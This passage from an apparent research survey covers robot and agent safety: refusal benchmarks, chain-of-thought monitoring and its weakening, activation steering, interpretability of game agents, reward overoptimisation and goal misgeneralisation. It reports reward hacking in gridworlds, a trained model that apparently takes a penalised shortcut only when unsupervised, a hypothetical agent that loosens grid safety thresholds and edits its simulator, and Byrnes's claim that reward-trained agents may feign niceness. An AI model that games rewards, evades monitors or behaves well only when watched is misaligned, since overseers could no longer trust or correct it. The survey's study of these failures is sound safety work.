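A test of a separate judge supports this reading. The researchers asked a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, whether each task was dangerous. From the instruction alone, it caught 92% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 25% of the safe ones. With camera images as well, it caught 83% and wrongly flagged 14%. The instruction was enough to identify most of the dangerous tasks, and the images mainly reduced false alarms. So the robots in HazardArena failed largely because they did not act on what the instruction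 contained, and a robot in the kitchen with the kettle would face a harder problem.

The judge also had gaps that more fluent language would not obviously fix. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the cases in which the robot damaged or threw away somebody's belongings. The robot makes the same movement whether it throws away rubbish or a treasured ring, so telling the two apart requires knowing what the object is and whose it is.

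### Reasoning in words before acting

If a model knows more than its actions reflect, writing out its reasoning first might help it act on that knowledge. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on AgentHarm by adding different instructions to the prompt. In the ReAct format, the model alternates written reasoning with actions.

| Added instruction | GPT-4o refusals | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refusals | Mistral Large 2 refusals |
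|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 85% | 1% |
| Think step by step | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| ReAct | 62% | 93% | 11% |
| Refuse harmful requests | 83% | 95% | 33% |

Thinking step by step barely helped, ReAct helped somewhat, and an explicit instruction to refuse helped the most. This suggests that what the model reasons about matters more than whether it reasons. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports a result consistent with this. When the system prompt included a refusal policy, Grok 4 reasoned explicitly about the policy and became less likely to carry out harmful tasks, both in chat and on AgentHarm.

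*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Its method, MOSAIC, adds a separate step for reasoning about safety and makes refusal one of the actions the agent can choose. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90% for GPT-4o and GPT-5, and they still completed 93% and 99% of harmless tasks respectively. The 0% starting point is suspiciously low, given that GPT-4o refused about half of AgentHarm, and it probably reflects a set-up that gave the agents no proper way to refuse. Because MOSAIC added the reasoning step and the refusal action together, it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed to the gain. The refusal action alone would fix the problem of browser agents that apologise and then carry on with the task.

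The evidence for robots is thinner. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which accompanied its Gemini Robotics models, grades a model's answers to questions about dangerous scenes and instructions. A good score shows that the model can recognise danger when asked, which is necessary for safe reasoning, but not that a robot will act on that recognition. The force study found that some kinds of reasoning can make models less safe. When Xie and colleagues had the models reason in more detail about geometry and physics, the models gave larger forces, and Asimov's law became less effective at stopping the harmful ones. The models focused on how to push, and less often considered whether they should.

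A robot would therefore need to reason about the specific hazard and move according to its conclusion. Chen and colleagues propose their paired tasks as a test for robot models that deliberate before they move. If such a model put the power bank on the tray but declined to put it on the stove, without training on refusal examples for either, that would be good evidence that the language model's knowledge was influencing the arm's movements.

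## Reading an agent's reasoning and internal state

A language model that outputs an apology and then makes a forbidden tool call has probably represented the danger internally at some point. Developers can look for signs of this in the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that many models write before they answer, and in the activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to an output. They can sometimes change the activations too.

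### Reasoning that people can read

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads the reasoning a language model writes. If a model planning the kettle's route writes that the child is close but the long way round would take eight steps, the monitor can stop the plan before the arm moves. This requires no recordings of scalds and no list of dangerous movements.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning works only if the important reasoning appears in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why one might expect it to. Language models process and act through human language, and prompting them to think out loud improves their abilities and moves more of the relevant computation into words. The network's design also helps, because an ordinary language model computes upward through its layers once per token, and results from the upper layers can get back to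 the lower ones only through the text it writes. A calculation too long for one pass therefore has to go partly through the text.

The paper also warns that when a model reasons aloud only because it was prompted to, its reasoning is less trustworthy, because it is under the same pressure as its answers to look helpful and harmless.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how much step-by-step reasoning a model can do without writing any of it down. As a rough illustration, a model with 100 layers can do about 100 steps in a row between one written token and the next.

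By late 2026, chain-of-thought monitoring had become less reliable for the strongest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that monitorability fell from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond the chain of thought.

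Some of the worry is about Astra's design, which uses recurrent depth, according to press reports. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes this as running the same layers several times before writing a token. Running 100 layers four times would give about 400 unwritten steps. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka replies that this doesn't by itself suppress visible reasoning, and that a larger model would have the same effect.

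A stronger objection applies to designs where later passes store results in a memory that earlier layers read at the next token. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* argues that the real reasoning could then go through this memory while the written text is filler, so the number of unwritten steps could grow with the length of the reply. It is unclear whether Astra works this way. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has promised more details of Astra's architecture and expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

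### Agents that never write anything down

An agent trained only on reward has no chain of thought. One network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, described below, uses nine layers of computation for each move and carries its memory over to the next move. In a puzzle with a limit of 120 moves, it can do 1,080 layers of computation in a row without producing any text.

A planner such as MuZero leaves a more useful record. Engineers can list the moves it considered and the return it predicted for each. For the kettle, the list might show the short route at 0.66 and the careful route at 0.48, which explains the choice but not whether the danger to the child affected either number. Engineers also can't check whether the child appears in the future situations MuZero predicted, because people can't read its internal state.

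A robot could write a plan in words before it moves, and a monitor could read that plan. This helps if the words determine the movement, which is worth testing before relying on the plan, because some browser agents have apologised and then clicked the search button.

### Weakening dangerous concepts in a robot model

Activation methods don't need the agent to write anything. They often treat a concept as a direction in the network's activations, like the refusal signal in models that use tools. A program can then steer the network by changing the activations:

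h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original list of numbers, v is the concept's direction, and α sets how much of the concept to add or remove.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, applied this idea to vision-language-action models. Their system is separate from the SAFE failure detector.

1. A vision-language model lists the objects and entities in the robot's training scenes, such as a bowl, a knife or a petrol can.
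2. A language model writes about 40 robot instructions for each concept and rates how dangerous the concept is, from 0 to 1.
3. The researchers run these instructions through the robot model with images, record its last-layer activations, and take the main direction in which they vary as that concept's direction.
4. When the robot is in use, a program estimates how much of each concept is present and weakens the most dangerous ones if their combined score is too high.

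For step 4, the program finds the amounts z that minimise

‖h − Dz‖² + α‖z‖₁ + β‖z‖²,

where D contains all the concept directions. The first term makes the concepts add up to something close to h, and the other two favour explanations that use few concepts in moderate amounts. Here α and β only set the strength of those two terms. The danger score is

s = w₁|z₁| + w₂|z₂| + …,

where each w is the language model's danger rating for a concept.

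Suppose the activations contain "petrol" at 0.8 and "stove" at 0.6, with danger ratings of 0.9 and 0.5. The score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02, which is above the usual threshold of 0.85. The program then cuts both amounts by 60%, to 0.32 and 0.24, rebuilds the activations with everything else unchanged, and lets the model choose its action.

Wen and colleagues tested this on plainly dangerous instructions (Libero-Harm), instructions that disguise harmful intent (BadRobot), and attacks on how a model turns prompts into actions (RoboPair).

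| Test | Model | Unsafe behaviour without defence | With SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Harm | OpenVLA | 84.7% | 7.8% |
| Libero-Harm | π0.5 | 86.3% | 9.1% |
| BadRobot | Llama-3.2-Vision | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| BadRobot | Qwen2-VL | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| RoboPair | LLaVA | 50.3% | 19.5% |

The two robot models in Libero-Harm lost less than three percentage points of success on ordinary tasks. With a written safety instruction in the prompt instead, unsafe behaviour was higher, at over 40%, and success on ordinary tasks fell by about ten points.

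The best earlier defence was almost as good on RoboPair, at 20.3%, though it produced fewer valid action sequences. The method also needs tuning, since making α 100 times smaller raised unsafe behaviour on BadRobot from 6% to 60%.

A fourth test, IS-Bench, puts agents in long household tasks where dangers appear along the way. Task success fell from 66.5% to 59.2%, while "safe success" rose from 27.3% to 72.5%. Wen and colleagues define safe success as finishing the task and meeting every safety condition that came up, so it should never exceed task success. The 72.5% figure does, probably because safe success was calculated only over finished tasks. If so, the share of all tasks that were both finished and safe rose from about 18% to about 43%.

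Only Libero-Harm tests models that output movements. The other tests use vision-language models as planners, and these models are closer to the chatbots for which researchers developed activation steering.

Libero-Harm also creates dangerous tasks by changing a few words in ordinary ones, for example by describing a can as full of petrol, so it doesn't test whether SAFE-Dict can tell a dangerous use of petrol from a safe one. One of the sentences used to teach SAFE-Dict the concept was "Move the gasoline can away from the heater for safety", which mentions the same objects as an instruction to move the can towards the heater. The danger score adds up concepts and has no term for how they relate, so a kettle above a child could get the same score as one moving away from her.

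Weakening a concept may also be the wrong correction in some cases. Removing petrol from an instruction about stoves is sensible, but a robot carrying a kettle should pay more attention to a nearby child. If the language model gave "child" a high danger rating, SAFE-Dict would instead weaken the robot's representation of the child.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method covers only dangers that someone anticipated and added to the dictionary. It does not handle unstable movements, perception failures or unexpected physical contact, any of which could plausibly cause a kettle to spill.

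### A maze network that sometimes ignores the cheese

The robot models in SAFE-Dict contain language models, but the agent studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) had never learned any language. Other researchers had trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the corner anyway. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new situations.

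The activations at one point in the network form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese. To check, they replaced those channels' values with values from another maze. The network's preferred move where the two routes divide changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

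They then made a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without cheese and subtracting:

v = activations(maze with cheese) − activations(same maze without cheese).

Subtracting v from the activations made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, without retraining. Adding v had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network seek the corner more, while subtracting it had no effect. Steering an agent away from a goal and steering it towards one therefore seem to be separate problems, and a method that works for one may not work for the other.

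The researchers also set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value at a chosen place in a cheese channel. The network often went there, as if the cheese had moved. It was harder to send the network to places far from its usual path to the corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the researchers had not found all the circuits that respond to cheese. An engineer who found and edited the kettle channels in a robot could also miss some of the circuits that respond to kettles.

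### A network that plans without words

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. DeepMind researchers trained a network to play it from reward, without giving it a world model or search program. The network behaved as if it planned, and two groups looked for plans inside it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction in which a box would next be pushed off it, if one ever would be. A second set predicted the direction from which the player would next enter each square. The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving.

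They then altered the network's activations to make it plan the longer of two routes in hand-made levels. At the third layer, this worked 98.8% of the time for the player's own route and 80.6% for a box's route, compared with 27.8% and 4.1% for random changes of a similar size.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used harder levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. It also helped to explain why the network sometimes walked in circles before making a push, which might look like a fault to anyone who watched only the behaviour. The network's plan changed 60% faster during those circles than at other times, so the extra steps seem to give it more time to compute.

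A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), found that many individual channels directly represent the tendency to move in a given direction, so researchers can read parts of the plan without training a probe.

It remains unclear how the network chooses its plan. Bush and colleagues think it searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, dropping routes that don't work. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each competing plan and didn't find one, though they say they have low confidence that no search takes place. An engineer could therefore read which route the agent intends to take without learning why it rejected the alternative, which is an important gap for safety.

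### Finding a concept and predicting an action

A probe can be accurate about something that has almost no effect on behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues measured both probe accuracy and the effect on behaviour. The first number in each row below is an F1 score, which penalises misses and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect probe. The second is how often editing the activations changed the network's action as intended.

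| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The network's activations contain fairly good information about the next box, but changing that information rarely changes what the network does. A robot's activations might likewise contain the child's position very accurately without that information affecting the arm. A safety team that found a "child" direction would still need to change the activations along it and see whether the kettle moved.

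The result for the player's direction is puzzling because Bush and colleagues could change that direction over 90% of the time. Their levels offered two simple routes, while Taufeeque and colleagues used levels that needed long plans, and the two groups also edited the activations differently. On the hard levels, once the researchers stopped editing a bad plan into the network, it usually made a better plan and followed it. It also tended to ignore edits that would have made it push a box into an obvious dead end.

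This is reassuring in a puzzle where the network has the right goal. But if a robot's reward favoured the short route over the child's head, and an engineer edited its plan to avoid that route, the robot might return to it as soon as the edit ended.

### Labels without language

SAFE-Dict gets its concepts and danger ratings from language models. An agent with no language needs its labels from elsewhere, and the two games offer some possible sources.

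In the maze, the researchers changed the scene and recorded how the activations differed. Engineers could do the same in a kitchen by comparing a robot's activations with and without a doll beside the table. The difference should give a direction for "child present", although part of it may represent "doll present".

The Sokoban labels come from the agent's own later behaviour. The researchers let the network finish a level and then labelled each square with what happened there. For the kitchen robot, they could label every moment at which the kettle would pass over the child's head within the next second. These labels depend on the movement and not on the outcome, so they avoid the luck problem of control tokens. The warning would have to come early, however, because a robot arm can take 50 steps in a second, whereas 50 moves is a long time in Sokoban.

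Both approaches depend on a person who already knows what to look for. Bush and colleagues could choose their labels because they understood the game and could guess what a plan for it would contain. It's much harder to label a recording by whether the robot threw away rubbish or a treasured ring. Somebody also has to decide which concepts are dangerous. SAFE-Dict uses a language model for this, but a network trained to find cheese can't make that judgment.

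### Do different systems learn the same concepts?

Some safety researchers expect activation methods to transfer because systems that learn about the same world should end up with similar representations of it. Kettles, children and heat are real features of the world, and representing them is useful to any agent that predicts events well. If this is right, a program could translate a robot's activations into a language model's and then into English, which would remove most of the labelling problem.

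The game studies give this some support. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of plans in a different type of network and in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man. Mini and colleagues found mostly consistent behaviour in more than a dozen maze networks trained with the cheese in different areas. The assumption that a concept is a direction was accurate enough to be useful in agents trained purely on reward.

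But a method can work on two systems that represent the world quite differently. The architecture of the Sokoban and maze networks arranges their activations as a map of the board, which makes it much easier to find a concept tied to a square. A language model has no such built-in map. SAFE-Dict does not support the argument much either, since its robot models began as models of images and text and inherited the concepts they share with language models.

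Reward also affects which concepts an agent needs. A robot trained only to clear tables quickly may represent the child as something that blocks the arm, without representing the risk of burns. Even a perfect translation of that representation would be "obstacle", which would not reveal the danger to the monitor. Similarly, the maze network learned the top-right corner as a goal only because the cheese had always been there during training.

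To test the argument directly, researchers could take a concept's direction from a language model, translate it into an agent trained only on reward, and see whether changing it altered the agent's behaviour as predicted. None of these studies tried that. Wen and colleagues came nearest with an easier test, in which they built a dictionary of concepts from IS-Bench and used it on Libero-Harm with the same vision-language model. Unsafe behaviour fell from 73.4% to 27.6%, compared with 10.9% for a dictionary built from Libero-Harm itself. So even within a single model, concepts collected from one set of household tasks worked less well on another.

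## Agents whose goals come from reward

A robot can represent a child's position accurately even if this doesn't affect where its arm moves. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that whether such knowledge makes a system careful depends on how the system learned to behave. He argues that language models behave well because of how they learned, and that other agents may not learn the same way.

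Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, is mostly concerned with what he calls "brain-like" AI, which nobody has built. It would learn from reward, plan with a model of the world and keep learning for as long as it ran. He expects its safety problems to resemble MuZero's more than a chatbot's. Much of his argument also applies to simpler agents whose goals come from reward.

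### Where the skill comes from

Byrnes asks why an AI does something skilful when it could have done countless useless things. For a language model, he thinks the answer is nearly always that a person would have written something similar in the same circumstances. Pretraining turns an observation, that the next letter in a document is "a", directly into a behaviour, writing "a". Because the same training produces both, the model picks up the decency in human writing along with the skill.

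Byrnes illustrates this with some guesses, in an example he admits is partly made up. An untrained network might write a correct proof of a hard theorem with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, training on human preferences to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95% of the improvement, though Byrnes says 99%. The example still gives a plausible picture of the language models of early 2025, in which later training mostly chose among behaviours that pretraining had already made possible.

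An agent that learns from reward can learn facts by watching people without gaining a reason to copy them. Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and will join it if it already wants ice cream. Most people also feel some desire to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate drives. Nobody has yet written a reward function that gives an AI the same drives.

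Suppose a planning robot learns from a thousand recordings of parents carrying kettles that they walk round children and shout when a kettle passes over one. The robot can use these facts to pursue whatever its reward function rewards. If it is rewarded for a clear table and penalized when a parent shouts, it might carry the kettle round children while a parent is home and over them when nobody is there to shout.

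A control token would have little effect in such a robot, because conditional training selects among kinds of behaviour that a model has learned to imitate, and this robot has not learned to imitate anyone. The same is true of MuZero and of the agents that Ineffable Intelligence wants to build. Today's vision-language-action models do copy human operators, so Byrnes's argument hardly applies to them yet.

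Byrnes goes much further. He thinks that if a future AI of this kind seems nice, people can be almost certain that it is pretending and will turn on them when it gets the chance. He argues that nice behaviour shows only that being nice has served the AI's goals so far. If cooperation serves its goals in 95% of situations, an agent without social drives has no reason to cooperate in the other 5%.

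This step is the easiest to dispute because it assumes an agent that can model its overseers and plan far ahead, and MuZero can do neither. The weaker claim, that an agent trained on reward has no built-in reason to be careful, does not depend on that assumption. This lack of care is enough to cause harm, since a kitchen robot can scald a child without deceiving anyone.

### A classifier as the reward

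Developers might reply that they can supply the missing reason by training a classifier on examples of good and bad behaviour and using its score as the reward. They already do something similar with chatbots, by training a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. Byrnes discusses this proposal in an imagined conversation with a researcher who works on language models.

His answer is that chatbots get only a gentle push from the reward model. Trainers usually limit how far the new model π can move from the pretrained model π₀, which amounts to maximising

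average r̂(x, y), subject to KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ K.

Here r̂ is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the language model's probabilities have changed, and K is the limit on that change. When trainers optimize much more strongly for the score, the language model produces strange outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

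The imagined researcher objects that these outputs are harmless. An over-trained chatbot that prints "bean bean bean" is less capable, so limiting the change makes it both safer and better, and the researcher asks why an agent would be different. Byrnes replies that the chatbot got its skill from pretraining, so too much reward training damages that skill, whereas the agent gets all of its skill from reward. With weak reward training, the agent would never learn to do anything, and training strong enough to make it competent would also make it good at finding the classifier's mistakes.

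The more harmful plans a planner considers, the more likely it is that the classifier will wrongly approve at least one. Suppose the classifier wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent. If the planner considers n harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Harmful plans considered | One in 1,000 passes | One in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
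| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |

Suppose a classifier misses one in every 1,000 harmful outputs. If a chatbot drafts one reply per attempt and 1% of its drafts are harmful, it will get a harmful reply past the classifier about once in 100,000 attempts. A planner that considers 10,000 harmful plans will get one past it almost every time. Making the classifier ten times more accurate helps only until the planner considers ten times as many plans.

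The planner can choose a harmful route simply because that route has a higher return. In the earlier kettle example, the short route over the child's head had a return of 0.66 and the careful route 0.48, so a planner would choose any version of the short route that the classifier approved. In practice, the classifier's mistakes on different versions are not independent. It might reject every version of the short route if it recognises the child's position, or approve them all if it cannot detect steam.

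Byrnes's other objection would apply even if the planner searched very little. A reward based on a classifier's verdicts could teach the agent either "don't do bad things" or "don't get caught doing bad things", and he expects it to learn the second. When the classifier catches the robot, training discourages both the dangerous movement and getting caught. When the classifier misses a dangerous shortcut, training rewards the shortcut, so the only examples that distinguish the two lessons favour the second.

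*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a small, well-known case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people giving feedback judged what they saw, so the hand could learn this without understanding that it was misleading them.

### How far developers can push a learned reward

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how quickly optimisation against a learned reward goes wrong. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked how the large one scored its answers.

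They used two kinds of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score generally kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were close to

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

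reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain over the starting model and α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data.

The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance, while the second falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Once a curve falls below zero, the optimised model is worse than the one the developers started with. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

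Best-of-n resembles a planner that considers many options, but its distance d from the original model grows slowly with n. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives d ≈ 2.4, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives only d ≈ 3.2. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each update starts from the model that the last update produced.

Some of the results support Byrnes. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, so the protection seems to come from optimising less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods.

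Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but exploited the reward model's errors no more than the smaller one did. The performance of both peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting model. Greater ability did not make the problem worse here, but the comparison covered only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may break down for a system capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

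More human judgements help, but very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on both the optimisation budget K and the number of comparisons M. In their simplified model, no method can gain more than

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is how much the quality of answers varies and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Optimising beyond K ≈ log(pM) gains nothing and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. If p is close to 1, a thousand comparisons give a logarithm of 7.6 and a million give 14.5, so a thousand times as much human effort raises the maximum gain by only about 38%.

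In tests that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A small safe gain may be enough for a chatbot that is already fairly good, but a robot that has to learn everything from a classifier's outputs needs a very large one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, take the argument to its limit. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, the agent does worse than one that acts at random unless the reward function contains at least

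(1/p) × D

bits of information about what its designer wants. Here p is the greatest chance, on average, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. The division by p is there because most of the safe outcomes a designer might describe will turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a long list. If describing one safe outcome takes about a terabyte and p is one in a million, the reward function needs something like a million terabytes.

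In Marklund and colleagues' model, an agent must be competent to be dangerous. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will fall over and lie there. By contrast, an imagined coding agent that runs an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator that tests its code.

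The theorem's least plausible assumption is that knowing how the designer feels about one outcome tells the agent nothing about any other. People's preferences do generalise, since a parent who doesn't want their child scalded on Monday won't want it on Tuesday either. The researchers relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, so that preferences generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups, and argue that the requirement can stay just as large. But optimists about language models think a learned reward can generalise across very different situations much as people do. The theorem assumes it can't, so it is unlikely to persuade them.

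Even a reward containing little information can provably produce better results than random behaviour if the designer limits how hard the agent optimises. This result does not cover imitation, which scores actions directly instead of their outcomes, so it does not apply to a robot that only copies its operators.

### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent can go wrong even when its reward function is correct. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The only reward was 10 for getting the coin. When they put the coin in a random place, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still skilfully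 avoiding obstacles.

The agent often collected the coin by accident because the coin lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a separate replication, reports that the trained agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time and a baseline agent 55.50%, and suggests that the small difference may come only from the trained agent being better at staying alive. A test that counted coins would therefore have made the agent look partly competent at the intended task, when it had learned a different one.

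Langosco and colleagues found the same thing with other kinds of clue. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They rewarded another agent for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and the delay lowered its return.

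In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The maze with the cheese required more variation, because the agent kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

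Developers of a kitchen robot would need to anticipate misleading clues in its training data. If the child always sat on the left in training, the robot might learn to keep the kettle to the right rather than away from the child. The developers could fix this with a few recordings of children on the right, but only if they noticed that there were none.

What the value function has learned matters more in agents that plan, because a planner uses it to compare options before any reward arrives. In CoinRun, the policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to favour a particular place in the level. A planner that relied on that value function could choose a bad plan even if its policy was good.

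Byrnes thinks people worry about this too much when an agent keeps learning, because the reward function corrects its value function as soon as it does something wrong. The CoinRun agent would soon learn to turn back for the coin if it kept getting rewards in the new levels. He makes an exception for actions that nobody can undo, such as an agent editing its own reward function. He makes another for actions that an agent avoids on purpose because they would change its goals, as some people avoid addictive drugs. Scalding a child surely belongs with the first exception, since a penalty afterwards would improve only the robot's next attempt.

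### Gridworlds, with and without language models

It would help to test these ideas on the same problems with both reinforcement-learning agents and language models. In 2017, DeepMind researchers introduced AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small grid games for reinforcement-learning agents. In the games about badly specified goals, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text so that language models could play them.

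In the boat race, the agent gets a reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, while the hidden score measures progress round the track. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile, and continued after writing in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got a hidden score of 48, close to the maximum.

The researchers deliberately told the models nothing about the purpose of each game, so confusion may explain some of the failures. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. Good scores could also be accidental. In a game about shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to pick up and walked into it.

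The training experiments are better evidence because they show how reward changes a model. Çağatan and Zhao trained four versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the reward the agent could see. Before training, the models played badly and showed no such gap between the visible reward and the hidden score.

| Game after training | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Boat race, 7 and 14 billion parameters | About 22 | About 0 |
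| Absent supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | About 25 | About 10 |
| Absent supervisor, 14 billion | About 40 | About 25 |

In the boat race, the trained models settled into the same back-and-forth loop. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a visible reward of only about 24 for its proper laps. The loop earned nearly as much, so training on that reward did little to favor laps.

The absent-supervisor game is close to Byrnes's distinction between doing no harm and not getting caught. A shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty. The visible reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is watching, while the hidden score always includes it. Çağatan and Zhao describe the trained models as locking into the shortcut, but the largest model's results suggest that it took the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. It got a high visible reward and a lower hidden score. If it had always taken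 the shortcut, it would have incurred the penalty whenever the supervisor was there, keeping its visible reward well below the maximum of about 40. The smaller model's results look more like those of an agent that took the shortcut regardless.

So training on reward may have taught the bigger model to behave well only when watched. This is an inference from two approximate averages, and the researchers ended those runs early because of the cost, but it is the pattern Byrnes predicts. The pattern also appeared in a model that had begun by imitating human text.

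Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt, letting the model see more of its own history, and rewarding randomness. None of these remedies worked, though the exploration prompt delayed the unsafe behavior. They think the models were competent enough to find a profitable strategy at once and therefore never tried the safe one.

Another game shows how a reward that seems harmless can teach the wrong behavior. The agent loses a point for every step, and the game ends when it reaches the goal or enters the surrounding water. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, because drowning quickly lost them fewer points than wandering. Training did work in a game where lava moved to new places and the visible reward was the true goal.

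### Learning that continues during use

Byrnes expects powerful agents to keep learning while people use them, as Oak Lab's agents are meant to. He expects them to learn much as scientists do, by generating ideas, selecting those that work and building on them. An agent that learns this way can discover plans that nobody considered when its developers tested it.

Suppose the kitchen robot learns after three months that it finishes sooner if it shuts the kitchen door. This keeps the child away from the kettle, but it also keeps out the parents, who used to interrupt. A classifier trained on the robot's earlier behaviour had no examples of a shut door and could easily score it as safe. The robot's goal may be the same, but its ways of reaching that goal have changed, so having passed the earlier tests no longer means the same thing.

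Byrnes doubts that having another AI supervise the agent would work for long. An agent that has spent six months planning a new company bases each decision on everything it has learned, so even a supervisor that checks only one decision in a thousand would need to learn nearly all of it too. He also argues that if new ideas can change the agent's goals, learning the same ideas could change the supervisor's.

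This is a serious problem for long projects and a smaller one for a kitchen robot. A person watching a recording can usually see whether the robot carried a kettle over a child's head without knowing what the robot did in the previous three months.

### What carries over anyway

Some researchers think the gap between the two kinds of AI is smaller than Byrnes suggests. Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2* that training on human feedback, interpretability and control (methods that keep an AI from doing damage even if it has bad goals) all seem to transfer straightforwardly. He also expects that if agents like MuZero become important again, developers will use language models as components of them, so the change will be gradual.

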